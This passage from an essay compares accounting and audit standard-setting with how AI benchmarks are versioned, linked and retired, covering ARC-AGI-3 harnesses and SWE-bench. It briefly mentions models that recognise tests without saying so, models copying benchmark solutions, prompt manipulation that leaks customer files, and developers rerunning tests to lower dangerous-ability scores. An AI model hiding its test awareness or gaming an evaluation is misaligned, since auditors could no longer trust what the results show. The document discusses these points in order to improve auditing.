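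Copying a complete set of standards was a sensible way to start, but it fixed the text at one date. In a letter to the AICPA, the SEC (2003) explained that drafts not adopted by about 26 April would miss the cut-off. Any later change would need rulemaking by both the PCAOB and the SEC. The AICPA kept revising its own standards and had rewritten nearly all of them by the end of 2011, while the PCAOB's copies changed only where the Board had time to amend them.

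In 2015 the PCAOB removed the word "Interim" from the title of the main rule, although it had not finished its promised review of the standards the rule covered. Auditors still had to follow the AICPA standards as they stood on 16 April 2003, except where the Board had changed them.

Four of the inherited standards covered the auditor's general responsibilities, independence, training and care. The PCAOB merged them into a new standard, AS 1000 (SEC, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules*, 2024). It proposed the standard in March 2023 and adopted it in May 2024, and the SEC approved it that August (PCAOB, *Auditing Standards in Effect*). AS 1000 took effect for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, so the four interim standards had lasted more than 21 years.

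Other interim standards have lasted longer. The Board adopted a replacement for the inherited quality control standards on the same day as AS 1000, according to Brasseur (2024), but it takes effect only on 15 December 2026. In 2026, PCAOB staff were still asking how firms used the interim attestation standards, the Journal of Accountancy reports. In November the Board proposed updating what it called outdated provisions on comfort letters, in which auditors give limited assurance about a company's figures to the banks selling its securities (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Proposes to Update Rules on Auditor Comfort Letters*). The comfort letter standard also came from the AICPA.

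For the four general standards, the delay probably did little harm. When the Board reviewed them, it reaffirmed the principles, including professional scepticism and reasonable assurance, and mostly changed the wording. In the same package, however, it cut the time for assembling an audit's final records from 45 days to 14, because electronic tools had made the old limit unnecessarily long.

An interim standard also needs a different kind of expiry date than an alert does. If the rule requiring auditors to take due care had lapsed in 2008, auditors would have had no such rule until the Board wrote another. It would be safer to set a date on which the publisher must vote in public on whether to renew the standard and must give reasons for postponing its replacement.

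### SAB 121, from issue to withdrawal

The SEC's staff also publish Staff Accounting Bulletins, which give the staff's views on how companies should apply accounting rules. The bulletins are formally neither rules nor interpretations by the Commission, and staff can issue them without consultation. They are addressed to companies but also matter to auditors, who check the resulting accounts.

On 31 March 2022 SEC staff issued SAB 121, on companies that hold crypto-assets for customers. A company that held $10 billion of its customers' bitcoin would have to show a liability of that amount on its balance sheet, with a matching asset. Custodians of ordinary shares and bonds don't normally record their customers' holdings on their balance sheets. Staff argued that crypto-assets carried unusual technological, legal and regulatory risks. Listed companies had to make the change in accounts for periods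 ending after 15 June, less than three months later.

The bulletin had some benefits. It called for disclosure as well as the new liability, and in May 2022 the crypto exchange Coinbase warned investors that its customers might be treated as unsecured creditors if it went bankrupt. Its chief executive attributed the warning to SAB 121. Several crypto companies collapsed later that year, so the risk that concerned the staff was real.

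Banks objected strongly to the accounting. Regulators tie the capital a bank must hold partly to the size of its balance sheet, so holding bitcoin for customers could become far more expensive than holding shares. Staff had made a choice with large commercial consequences without giving the banks a chance to comment.

In October 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SAB 121 was a rule under the law that lets Congress review agency rules. It rejected the SEC's argument that a statement by staff fell outside that law. Both houses voted to overturn the bulletin in May 2024, but President Biden vetoed the resolution. In September 2024 the SEC's chief accountant described circumstances in which staff would not object if a bank left customers' crypto-assets off its balance sheet.

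SEC staff withdrew SAB 121 on 23 January 2025, three days after a new administration took office. In a new bulletin, SAB 122, they told companies to return to the general rules, under which an American company records a liability for a loss that is probable and that it can reasonably estimate. They again acted without consultation. Companies had to apply the change to earlier periods too, so accounts they had already published were no longer directly comparable with the new ones.

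### Can staff guidance avoid making rules?

Supporters of staff guidance can point to the alert of April 2009. Auditors needed to know how existing duties applied to a change made 12 days earlier, and consulting on the guidance first would have delayed the answer until most of that season's work was over. The alert created no new offence, and staff could have corrected a mistake as quickly as they had written the alert. Audit firms also ask for advice, and in 2026 the PCAOB opened a consultation process for requesting staff views on applying its standards.

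The objection is that firms can't safely ignore advice from the organisation that inspects them. They may write it into their manuals even when they disagree, and inspectors will then find that everybody follows it. SAB 121 strongly supports this objection, because the SEC's staff review companies' filings. A company that rejected the bulletin would have had to defend its accounts to the people who wrote it.

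In its proposal for AS 1000, the PCAOB would have required auditors to "take into account" relevant guidance, including the Board's own guidance and the explanations published with its rules. The CAQ (2023), which speaks for audit firms, objected that this was too broad. Other critics asked which documents counted and what auditors should do if the explanation published with a draft rule conflicted with the one published with the final rule. In response, the Board limited the duty to interpretations.

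If firms already treated all guidance as binding, they had less reason to resist a formal duty to consider it, but they may have feared that courts and inspectors would enforce that duty more strictly than an informal one. CAQ's *Comment Letter Analysis* (2023) listed an expansion of auditors' responsibilities as the first theme of the 28 letters on the proposal, although the Board had described its changes as clarifications. An investor group wanted the Board to put all its rules, releases and guidance in one place, which would have helped whichever view was correct.

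The claim that staff guidance makes no rules is most convincing when staff point out a problem and let auditors decide how to respond. It is much less convincing when staff choose one answer where the rules allow several. Suppose the publisher of an AI audit manual warns that newer models may recognise a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Auditors can act on that warning in different ways, and if the publisher waited for a consultation, some would keep relying on a method that no longer works. But if the publisher announces that a model fails when its behaviour changes in more than 2% of paired tests, it has set a threshold, even if it calls the document an alert.

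An urgent threshold may still be necessary. The publisher could issue it at once, open it to comments the same day, and let it lapse after six months unless a panel confirms it and answers the comments. Until the panel confirms it, auditors could depart from it if they explained why, as they can with a PCAOB interpretation. This would work only if whoever supervises the auditors accepted good explanations.

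### The Emerging Issues Task Force

In 1984 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, set up a permanent body for urgent questions, the Emerging Issues Task Force, because companies were inventing transactions faster than the board could write standards. Its members come from audit firms, companies and users of accounts, and the SEC's chief accountant or a deputy attends as an observer. The task force looks for an answer within the existing rules before companies settle into different practices.

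The task force can act very quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies asked whether they could report the resulting losses separately as "extraordinary items". The members discussed this on 21 September and settled it on 28 September, 17 days after the attacks. They said no, partly because nobody could reliably separate the effects of the attacks from those of an already weakening economy.

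Originally, the members' consensus was enough to settle an issue, and the SEC's staff expected listed companies to follow it. After Enron's collapse, the FASB began to require a vote of its own board as well, and it later added a period for public comment. These steps gave outsiders a say but used up much of the time saved. A recent narrow question, about companies that offer bondholders extra value to convert their bonds into shares, took two years to go from draft to required use, which is not especially quick. The FASB published a draft answer in December 2023 and the final text in November 2024, for financial years beginning after 15 December 2025.

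The task force's narrow remit is a second limit. It can decide how an existing principle applies to a new kind of contract, but it can't replace a principle that no longer works. Accountants can also apply its narrow answers to questions it didn't consider. In 1990 the task force took up an issue about leases involving separate legal entities created to own an asset and borrow against it. The discussion produced a figure of 3% of the assets as the minimum that outside investors should put at risk. The SEC's observer said some cases would need more, but accountants came to treat 3% as sufficient and applied it to many entities that had nothing to do with leases.

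Enron used the 3% test to keep entities and their debts off its balance sheet, and some of those entities turned out not to meet even that test. The test came from an answer to a question about leases, and it had shaped company accounts for more than a decade when the FASB replaced the approach for such entities in January 2003.

AI auditors could use a similar panel for questions such as whether a criterion written for one model also covers a group of models working together. Each answer should state which systems it covers and list any provisional numbers with a review date, because the 3% figure needed these limits.

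### SOC 2: criteria and points of focus

Customers who entrust data to a cloud provider often ask for a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report, in which an independent accountant reports on the provider's controls over security and, if the provider chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. AI developers also obtain SOC 2 reports, but these cover controls over information systems and don't assess what a model can do.

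The accountant judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which date from 2017. The AICPA had published the draft in September 2016, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity* (2017). The 61 criteria are all worded broadly. For example, one requires the provider to control access to protected information. Under each criterion the AICPA lists "points of focus", features that good controls often have, such as encrypting data or keeping an inventory of equipment.

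A provider has to meet the relevant criteria, but its controls don't have to address every point of focus, as Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains. For example, a company without its own computer room can meet a physical access criterion differently from a company that runs a data centre.

The AICPA can revise its points of focus, which advise auditors on what to look for, without changing the criteria themselves. In 2022 it updated the points of focus to cover new technological threats, confidentiality and privacy, but left the criteria alone (EY, 2022). Customers could therefore still compare reports against the same criteria.

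The weakness is that much depends on the auditor. Suppose a provider connects a language model to its customers' files, and an outsider can trick the model into revealing them. The broad criterion on access already covers this problem. A good auditor will test for it even without a point of focus, but a hurried one may check only passwords and encryption and conclude that the provider has met the criterion. This is a realistic worry, because accountants quoted by the Journal of Accountancy warn that demand for fast, high-volume SOC reports threatens the reports' quality.

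On 28 October 2026 the AICPA proposed changing the criteria as well. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft would:

- merge criteria that overlap and remove those no longer needed
- add criteria in areas that need more attention
- reword the rest to a consistent standard
- add points of focus on AI, including governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data and automated decisions.

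The AICPA is taking comments on the new edition until 15 January 2027. If approved, it would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, although auditors could adopt it earlier. A companion proposal in November covers the criteria for describing a provider's system in the report (O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The AICPA is also piloting a certification for AI agents with an insurance-related company.

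Merging and adding criteria justifies a long transition, because providers may have to redesign controls and customers will need to understand why reports look different. The new AI points of focus don't need a long transition, and the AICPA could publish them as soon as it has dealt with the comments. It updated the points of focus separately from the criteria in 2022. Under the current plan, auditors who don't adopt the edition early can start SOC 2 engagements throughout 2027 without using any of the new AI points.

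## Versions of AI tests: repeating results and comparing them over time

AI test scores are harder to compare than SOC 2 reports, even when the tests have the same name. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3: 100% and 70.3%.

Both scores are correct. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, ran the same model with two different pieces of software around it.

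### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. A harness is the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves.

ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to how this affected its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out each game repeatedly while forgetting how the game began.

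OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products: one keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises old messages instead of dropping them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it left out such company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize had added a second harness that uses them, the Provider Adapter, and promised to report results from both harnesses.

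| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The GPT-6 figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from Faisal. The last figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. The harness was almost certainly the Provider Adapter, because Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard one.

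Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the Provider Adapter. The gap between the two scores ranges from about 17 to 48 points, so no fixed correction can convert one into the other. The adapter also leaves almost no room to measure progress. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its predecessor by 7.6 points with the standard harness but by only 0.1 with the adapter.

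The right harness for an audit depends on what the report will claim. The standard harness suits comparing models under equal conditions. It would be a poor choice for showing that a model can't do something dangerous, because any customer can switch on the settings it leaves out. An audit of dangerous abilities should use the strongest setup a capable user could assemble, and report the standard result next to it for comparison.

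Readers will confuse scores from different harnesses if the harness isn't labelled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%, without naming the harness beside the figure. Many people then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the outlet made this mistake too. Astra's score on the standard harness was 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's. ARC Prize's own results table could cause the same confusion because it lists Sol's 7.78% and GPT-6.2's 100.00% in one column.

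### What identifies a result

To make a result traceable, auditors need to pin the test, meaning that they record the exact version of every component. The name of the test and the name of the model aren't enough:

| Component | What to record | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The dated version, rather than the product name | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3.26% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, and its October snapshot scored 5.81% |
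| Task set | The exact tasks, and who has been able to see them | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones |
| Prompts | Every instruction the model receives | ARC Prize reworded its default prompt in June 2026 |
| Tools and memory | What the model can use, and what it remembers | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% or 100% |
| Compute budget | Reasoning effort, time and spending limits | GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness |
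| Grader | The program, person or model that marks the answers | See the example below |
| Scoring rule | How marks become a score | People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% |
| Number of runs | How many, and whether the score is an average or the best | OpenAI says results usually vary by a few points |

The effect of reasoning on GPT-6 Astra's score depended on the harness. On the standard harness, the score varied widely with how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, and the model did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level. An auditor who measured the effect of reasoning on one harness would therefore learn very little about its effect on the other.

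Scores can also vary between task sets in ways that surprise people who know the test well. ARC Prize keeps its semi-private games off the internet, though it has to send them to AI companies' servers during testing. The ARC Prize testing policy describes the public games as harder, so a model should score higher on the semi-private ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public ones. Practice on the public games or ordinary variation between runs could explain this.

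The change to the ARC-AGI-3 prompt is easy to miss because the test kept the same name. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, the new prompt explicitly invites the model to carry useful context forward and explains that the harness will execute the last move the model mentions. This is probably a better prompt, and a model that had been losing track of its plans could score higher with it.

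Spending limits affect scores because a run that reaches its limit leaves tasks unfinished, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as wrong. The testing policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. ARC Prize was probably right to let them finish, since stopping them would have made the scores reflect its budget more than the model's ability. An audit report should state the limit the tester actually applied.

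### Why the number of runs matters

ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average of several, so chance can raise or lower a score. For example, if a test has 100 tasks and a model has an even chance of solving each one, its average score is 50%, but the standard deviation of a single run is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or five percentage points. About 27% of runs would miss the average by more than five points. Averaging four runs cuts the standard deviation to 2.5 points.

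A different model might always solve the same 50 tasks and never solve the others. It would also average 50%, but its score wouldn't vary between runs. An auditor therefore can't tell how noisy a test is from the number of tasks, and can only find out by running it several times.

Developers can cheat by running a test repeatedly. TNW reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. In an audit of dangerous abilities, a developer would be tempted to rerun the test until the score falls. The criterion should fix the number of runs in advance, use their average score, and require the report to include every run.

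### How test suites record changes

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, which the research group EleutherAI maintains, gives each test its own version number, separate from the software's. Contributors are supposed to raise a test's number whenever they make a change that breaks comparison with earlier scores. The number appears next to the score, so a reader can see when two results come from different versions.

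Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, also lets a test's author set a version number, but its logs are more useful because they record the model's name, settings, code revision and software package versions, along with each question, answer and mark. The logs contain only information available to the software, so if a tester requests a model by its product name, they won't show which snapshot the company supplied that day.

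MLCommons, an industry consortium, gives a single version number to its whole AILuminate benchmark, which measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers. Version 1.0 came out in December 2024, and version 1.1 added French two months later. Most of the benchmark's grades depend on how a chatbot compares with reference models. If MLCommons replaced these with safer ones, a chatbot could drop a grade for the same answers, so the reference models need to stay fixed too.

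METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. In January 2026 it released version 1.1 of these time-horizon estimates, which used 228 tasks instead of 170 and ran on Inspect instead of METR's own software. METR also re-estimated a range of earlier models. This is better than only changing the version number, because readers can compare old and new models on the same version.

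The number in ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, marks a new kind of test that uses games, rather than a revision of ARC-AGI-2, which used still puzzles. ARC Prize keeps a public record of changes to its software, and ARC Prize (2025) published a change log when it replaced the task sets for its yearly competition. But a small change, such as the new prompt, does not change the test's name.

After launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed five of the results on its web page, TNW reports. The model's published hallucination rate, meaning how often it made things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI pointed out that scores often shift in the final hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed when they revise a published figure. Auditors should do the same when they revise their own figures.

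### Which changes should count as major

When a test serves as an audit criterion, its version number should show whether a change could alter who passes. MITRE's version numbers show how much text has changed, but a new sentence in the prompt may affect results more than fifty pages of new documentation.

| Change to the test | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text that neither the model nor the grader sees | Minor | It can't affect a score |
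| Correct a wrong answer in the marking key | Minor, if no result crosses the threshold | The publisher can mark saved answers again and state the exact effect |
| Add runs and average them | Minor | The expected score stays the same |
| Reword the prompt | Major, unless a trial shows no effect | The model may behave differently |
| Change the tools, memory or compute budget | Major, unless a trial shows no effect | The ARC-AGI-3 results show how large the effect can be |
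| Replace the grader | Major, unless a trial shows no effect | The same answer may get a different mark |
| Add, remove or replace tasks | Major | The test may become harder or cover something else |
| Change the scoring rule or the threshold | Major | It changes the meaning of a pass |

In such a trial, the publisher would run several reference models several times on each version. The change could count as minor if no model's average moved by more than an agreed amount, perhaps one point, and none crossed the threshold. The publisher should choose the amount before seeing the results.

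At least one of the reference models should be recent. Keeping a model's private reasoning between moves has no effect on an old model that doesn't produce any. If testers had tried OpenAI's two settings only on such models, they would have classed them as a minor change, even though the settings tripled Sol's score.

### Repeating, reproducing and comparing

An auditor who repeats a run uses the same model, tasks, software and settings as before. If the score changes by more than the usual noise, something in the setup was different. ARC Prize makes runs easier to repeat by publishing its software, the configuration for each model and recordings of the games.

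Outsiders still can't repeat an official run in full, because they don't have the semi-private games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports the best scores only on non-public tasks, to reduce the risk that a model has already seen them. The secrecy is worth this drawback, but somebody independent needs confidential access. A further problem is that the Provider Adapter relies on reasoning hidden from the tester and on a summary produced by the AI company, and the company could change either without the tester noticing.

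Reproducing a finding independently is a stronger check than repeating a run, because a different team may use its own software and tasks. The July dispute led to an example. OpenAI had found that one of its models did much better on the public games when it could remember its reasoning. In September ARC Prize, which had no stake in OpenAI's result, tested a newer model on the semi-private games and also found a large improvement, though the scores differed.

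Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. To reproduce that finding, someone else would need to run both harnesses on the same games.

Repeating a test carefully doesn't make scores from different versions comparable. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes an index that combines several benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on it in early September. The company rebuilt the index with harder tasks the next day, TNW reports, and by late November it had reached version 5.0.1. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 that month, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Because the two scores come from different versions of the index, the one-point difference is almost useless for judging how much the model had improved.

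The meaning of "human level" can change between versions of a test, so the phrase doesn't help in comparing their results. Two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each task, and at least two solved it. The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is the median number of moves among the people who finished a level.

### When a model or grader is no longer available

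Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the run, try a better prompt or check a disputed result. An auditor who saved the model's answers can mark them again with a corrected key and search them for something the first audit overlooked, but can't use them to find out what the model would have done on a new task. The model also can't be included in later comparisons between versions of the test, because it will never have a score on the new version.

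Open-weight models are safer as reference models because anyone can download and keep them. The auditor should also keep the software needed to run them. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so auditors can't use them to see how a test behaves at the highest scores.

Many tests use a language model to grade written answers. If that model is no longer available, its replacement can change the result even when the tested system stays the same, because graders make different mistakes. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe. The old grader catches 90% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, so it reports an unsafe rate of 0.90 × 5 + 0.02 × 95, or 6.4%. A better grader catches 95% and wrongly flags 1%, so it reports 0.95 × 5 + 0.01 × 95, or 5.7%, which makes the chatbot appear safer although its answers haven't changed. If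 a criterion required a rate below 6%, the chatbot would fail with the old grader and pass with the new one.

While both graders are available, the publisher can mark the same answers with each of them and have people check the disagreements. If the old grader has gone, the publisher can still mark the old answers with the new one. It can no longer find out how the old grader would have marked a new model. Publishers should therefore do the double marking before switching, and keep a set of answers that people have marked. (ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem because a program counts the moves.)

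### Linking two versions

When a harder version replaces an old one, a publisher can sometimes translate scores between them. Suppose that an audit criterion requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 55% or more on version 1 of a hacking test. The publisher runs three reference models on both versions:

| Reference model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 42% |
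| C | 60% | 54% |

Ten points on version 1 correspond to 12 points on version 2, so the slope of the line is 1.2. Model A's score gives the rest, because 1.2 × 40 is 48, which is 18 more than its actual score of 30. The formula is:

v2 = 1.2 × v1 − 18

A score of 55 on version 1 therefore corresponds to 1.2 × 55 − 18 = 48 on version 2. If the publisher forgot to lower the threshold from 55 to 48, model C would need extra safeguards under version 1, where it scores 60, but not under version 2, where it scores 54.

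The formula is reliable only near the scores used to derive it. It predicts that a model that scored 10 on version 1 would score −6 on version 2, and that a model with a perfect score would get 102. Neither is possible, so the real relationship must bend somewhere outside the range from 40 to 60, but results from the three reference models aren't enough to locate the bend.

Even if the line stayed straight, errors would grow with distance from the reference models' average score. Suppose that each version 2 score has a standard error of three points and that the version 1 scores are exact. The standard error of the line at a version 1 score of *x* is then 3 × √(1/3 + (*x* − 50)²/200), which is about two points at 55 and almost nine at 90. The larger error matters more for frontier models, which are likely to score above every reference model the publisher has been able to keep. An error of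 two points can also change the result in a close case, so a model that scores 47 on version 2 is worth re-examining.

A more serious failure occurs when the new version measures something different. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 both scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 scored 90.4% and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. On the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 30.16% and GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. Any formula that predicted ARC-AGI-3 scores from ARC-AGI-1 scores would have given both models the same result. ARC-AGI-3 uses games that demand exploration and memory, which the still puzzles in the earlier versions hardly test.

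The hacking test could fail in the same way. Version 1 might ask models to exploit flaws that are already public, while version 2 also asks them to find new ones. The three reference models could still fall on a line if each were as good at one task as at the other. A new model unusually good at finding flaws would score far above that line, and the linked threshold of 48 would no longer mean the same level of danger.

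Exam boards reserve "equating" for versions that are built to the same specification and whose scores can be used interchangeably. An AI test publisher should meet that standard before it uses a formula to convert a threshold from one version to the next. It could test the formula by predicting the version 2 scores of a few models that it didn't use to fit it, including one with unusual strengths. If the predictions are far off, the panel responsible for the criterion has to set a new threshold by examining what models with different version 2 scores can do.

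## When an AI test should be retired

Setting a new threshold takes a panel a lot of work, so a publisher shouldn't drop a test merely because it is old or its scores are high. Tests wear out in several ways, and each needs its own evidence:

| Reason to retire | What has gone wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best models score so close to the ceiling that the test can't tell them apart | Repeated runs of several leading models, and an estimate of the highest score a model could honestly get |
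| Contamination | Models saw the answers in training | Models that reproduce details the task doesn't give, or do much worse on fresh tasks of the same kind |
| Faulty items | The marking rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones | Expert checks of a random sample, including tasks that models pass |
| Changed use | People now use models in ways the test leaves out | A comparison of the test's set-up with current use |
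| Lost link to the risk | A high score says little about the harm in question | A comparison of scores with performance in the real activity |

In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) give a similar list of seven criteria. They set no numerical limits and expect precedents to build up as in case law. They also allow partial deprecation, in which the publisher withdraws or repairs only the faulty part of a test. One of their examples is MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Researchers estimated that 6.49% of its questions had errors, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. A publisher could withdraw the virology questions and keep the rest, but an auditor assessing biological weapons risk may need the virology questions most.

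A test can also have sound questions and still say little about risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that written or simulated tasks may not predict what happens in a laboratory, and that models can solve some genetic-sequence tasks from clues as simple as the sequence's length. Coding tests have a similar problem. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that had passed a well-known test. (The models had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would, so this isn't a measure of the best they could do.)

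### How common is saturation?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text-based tests. It calls a test saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the top models cluster at a lower score, the test has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

Their index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best model and the fifth best, divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks. They count 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 tests reached it. The rate was already 42.9% among tests less than two years old, and 54.5% among those older than five years. The rise with age was not statistically significant on its own, but when the researchers analysed all the factors together, age and a small number of tasks were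 the most consistent predictors of saturation.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the standard error. To stop a few enormous tests from dominating, they treat each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of tasks. For example, a test with 400 tasks would be treated as having 20. If the best model scored 95% and the fifth best 92%, the test's index would be 0.86 and it would count as saturated. With all 400 tasks, the index would be 0.05. When the researchers checked the effect of this choice, the ranking of tests barely changed, but only 18.3% of tests stayed in the same band out of five. The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the ceiling, so scores on some of the 29 tests may only have stagnated.

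### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before anyone fixed the problem. The model writes a fix, which must pass hidden software tests. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and published 500 of them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The test mattered for safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described completing software tasks autonomously as a key part of the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in the company's safety policy.

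On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%):

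- In 49 tasks, the hidden tests insisted on details that the task never mentioned. One accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`, a name the model had no way of knowing.
- In 26 tasks, the hidden tests checked for extra features. One task described a single problem, while its tests covered three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% is the error rate among the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that models tended to fail, so it doesn't apply to the whole test. But the 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty, well above Epoch AI's own earlier estimate of 5–10%, given in *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved all the tasks except those 82 would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% was much closer to the ceiling than it looked.

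OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible without inside knowledge. For one of them, its written reasoning mentioned when a project had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions. These examples show that the models had been trained on some answers, but OpenAI didn't report how common this was, so readers can't tell how many points contamination added.

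Several people disagreed with the decision. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* reports that SWE-bench's original creators thought the test would be saturated only at 87–95%. One of them, Press (2026), argued that models can't simply have memorised the answers, because they scored near 0% when the test was new. Those early scores show that training on public code wasn't enough by itself, but newer models may memorise more of their training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI had a strategic motive, since contamination can make rivals' models look better. If so, SWE-bench Pro was an odd replacement for OpenAI to recommend, because its own models were well behind the leaders on that test, according to Latent Space.

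In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on the retired test. One commenter in the online discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* hadn't been sure such a score was possible. The model must have solved at least about 51 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had called faulty, even if it solved all 418 of the others. According to the summary page *SWE-bench*, Anthropic used another Claude model to estimate how likely each solution was to be memorised, and argued that contamination did not explain the improvement. The model may have been good at guessing a project's conventions, or OpenAI's engineers may have wrongly judged some tasks impossible. Examining the solutions to the faulted tasks would help show which explanation is right.

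### The replacement fails too

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has longer tasks in several programming languages. The day after OpenAI recommended it, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many of the hidden tests barely checked the requested feature. One task's tests required a wrong answer because Scale AI had copied them from a version of the project that still had the bug. The post's author begged readers not to switch. Others did switch, including the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, whose *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that its public dashboard had moved to the new test.

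On 8 July, 135 days after making its recommendation, OpenAI agreed with the author's view and retracted it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By the time of the retraction, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks.

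OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination in February, but it should also have audited the tasks before recommending them. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a random sample of just 20 would contain six broken ones on average.

Some faults can be dealt with without retiring the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of later changes. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes such records and blocks internet access, which stops this kind of cheating without changing any tasks.

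### A danger test that every new model passes

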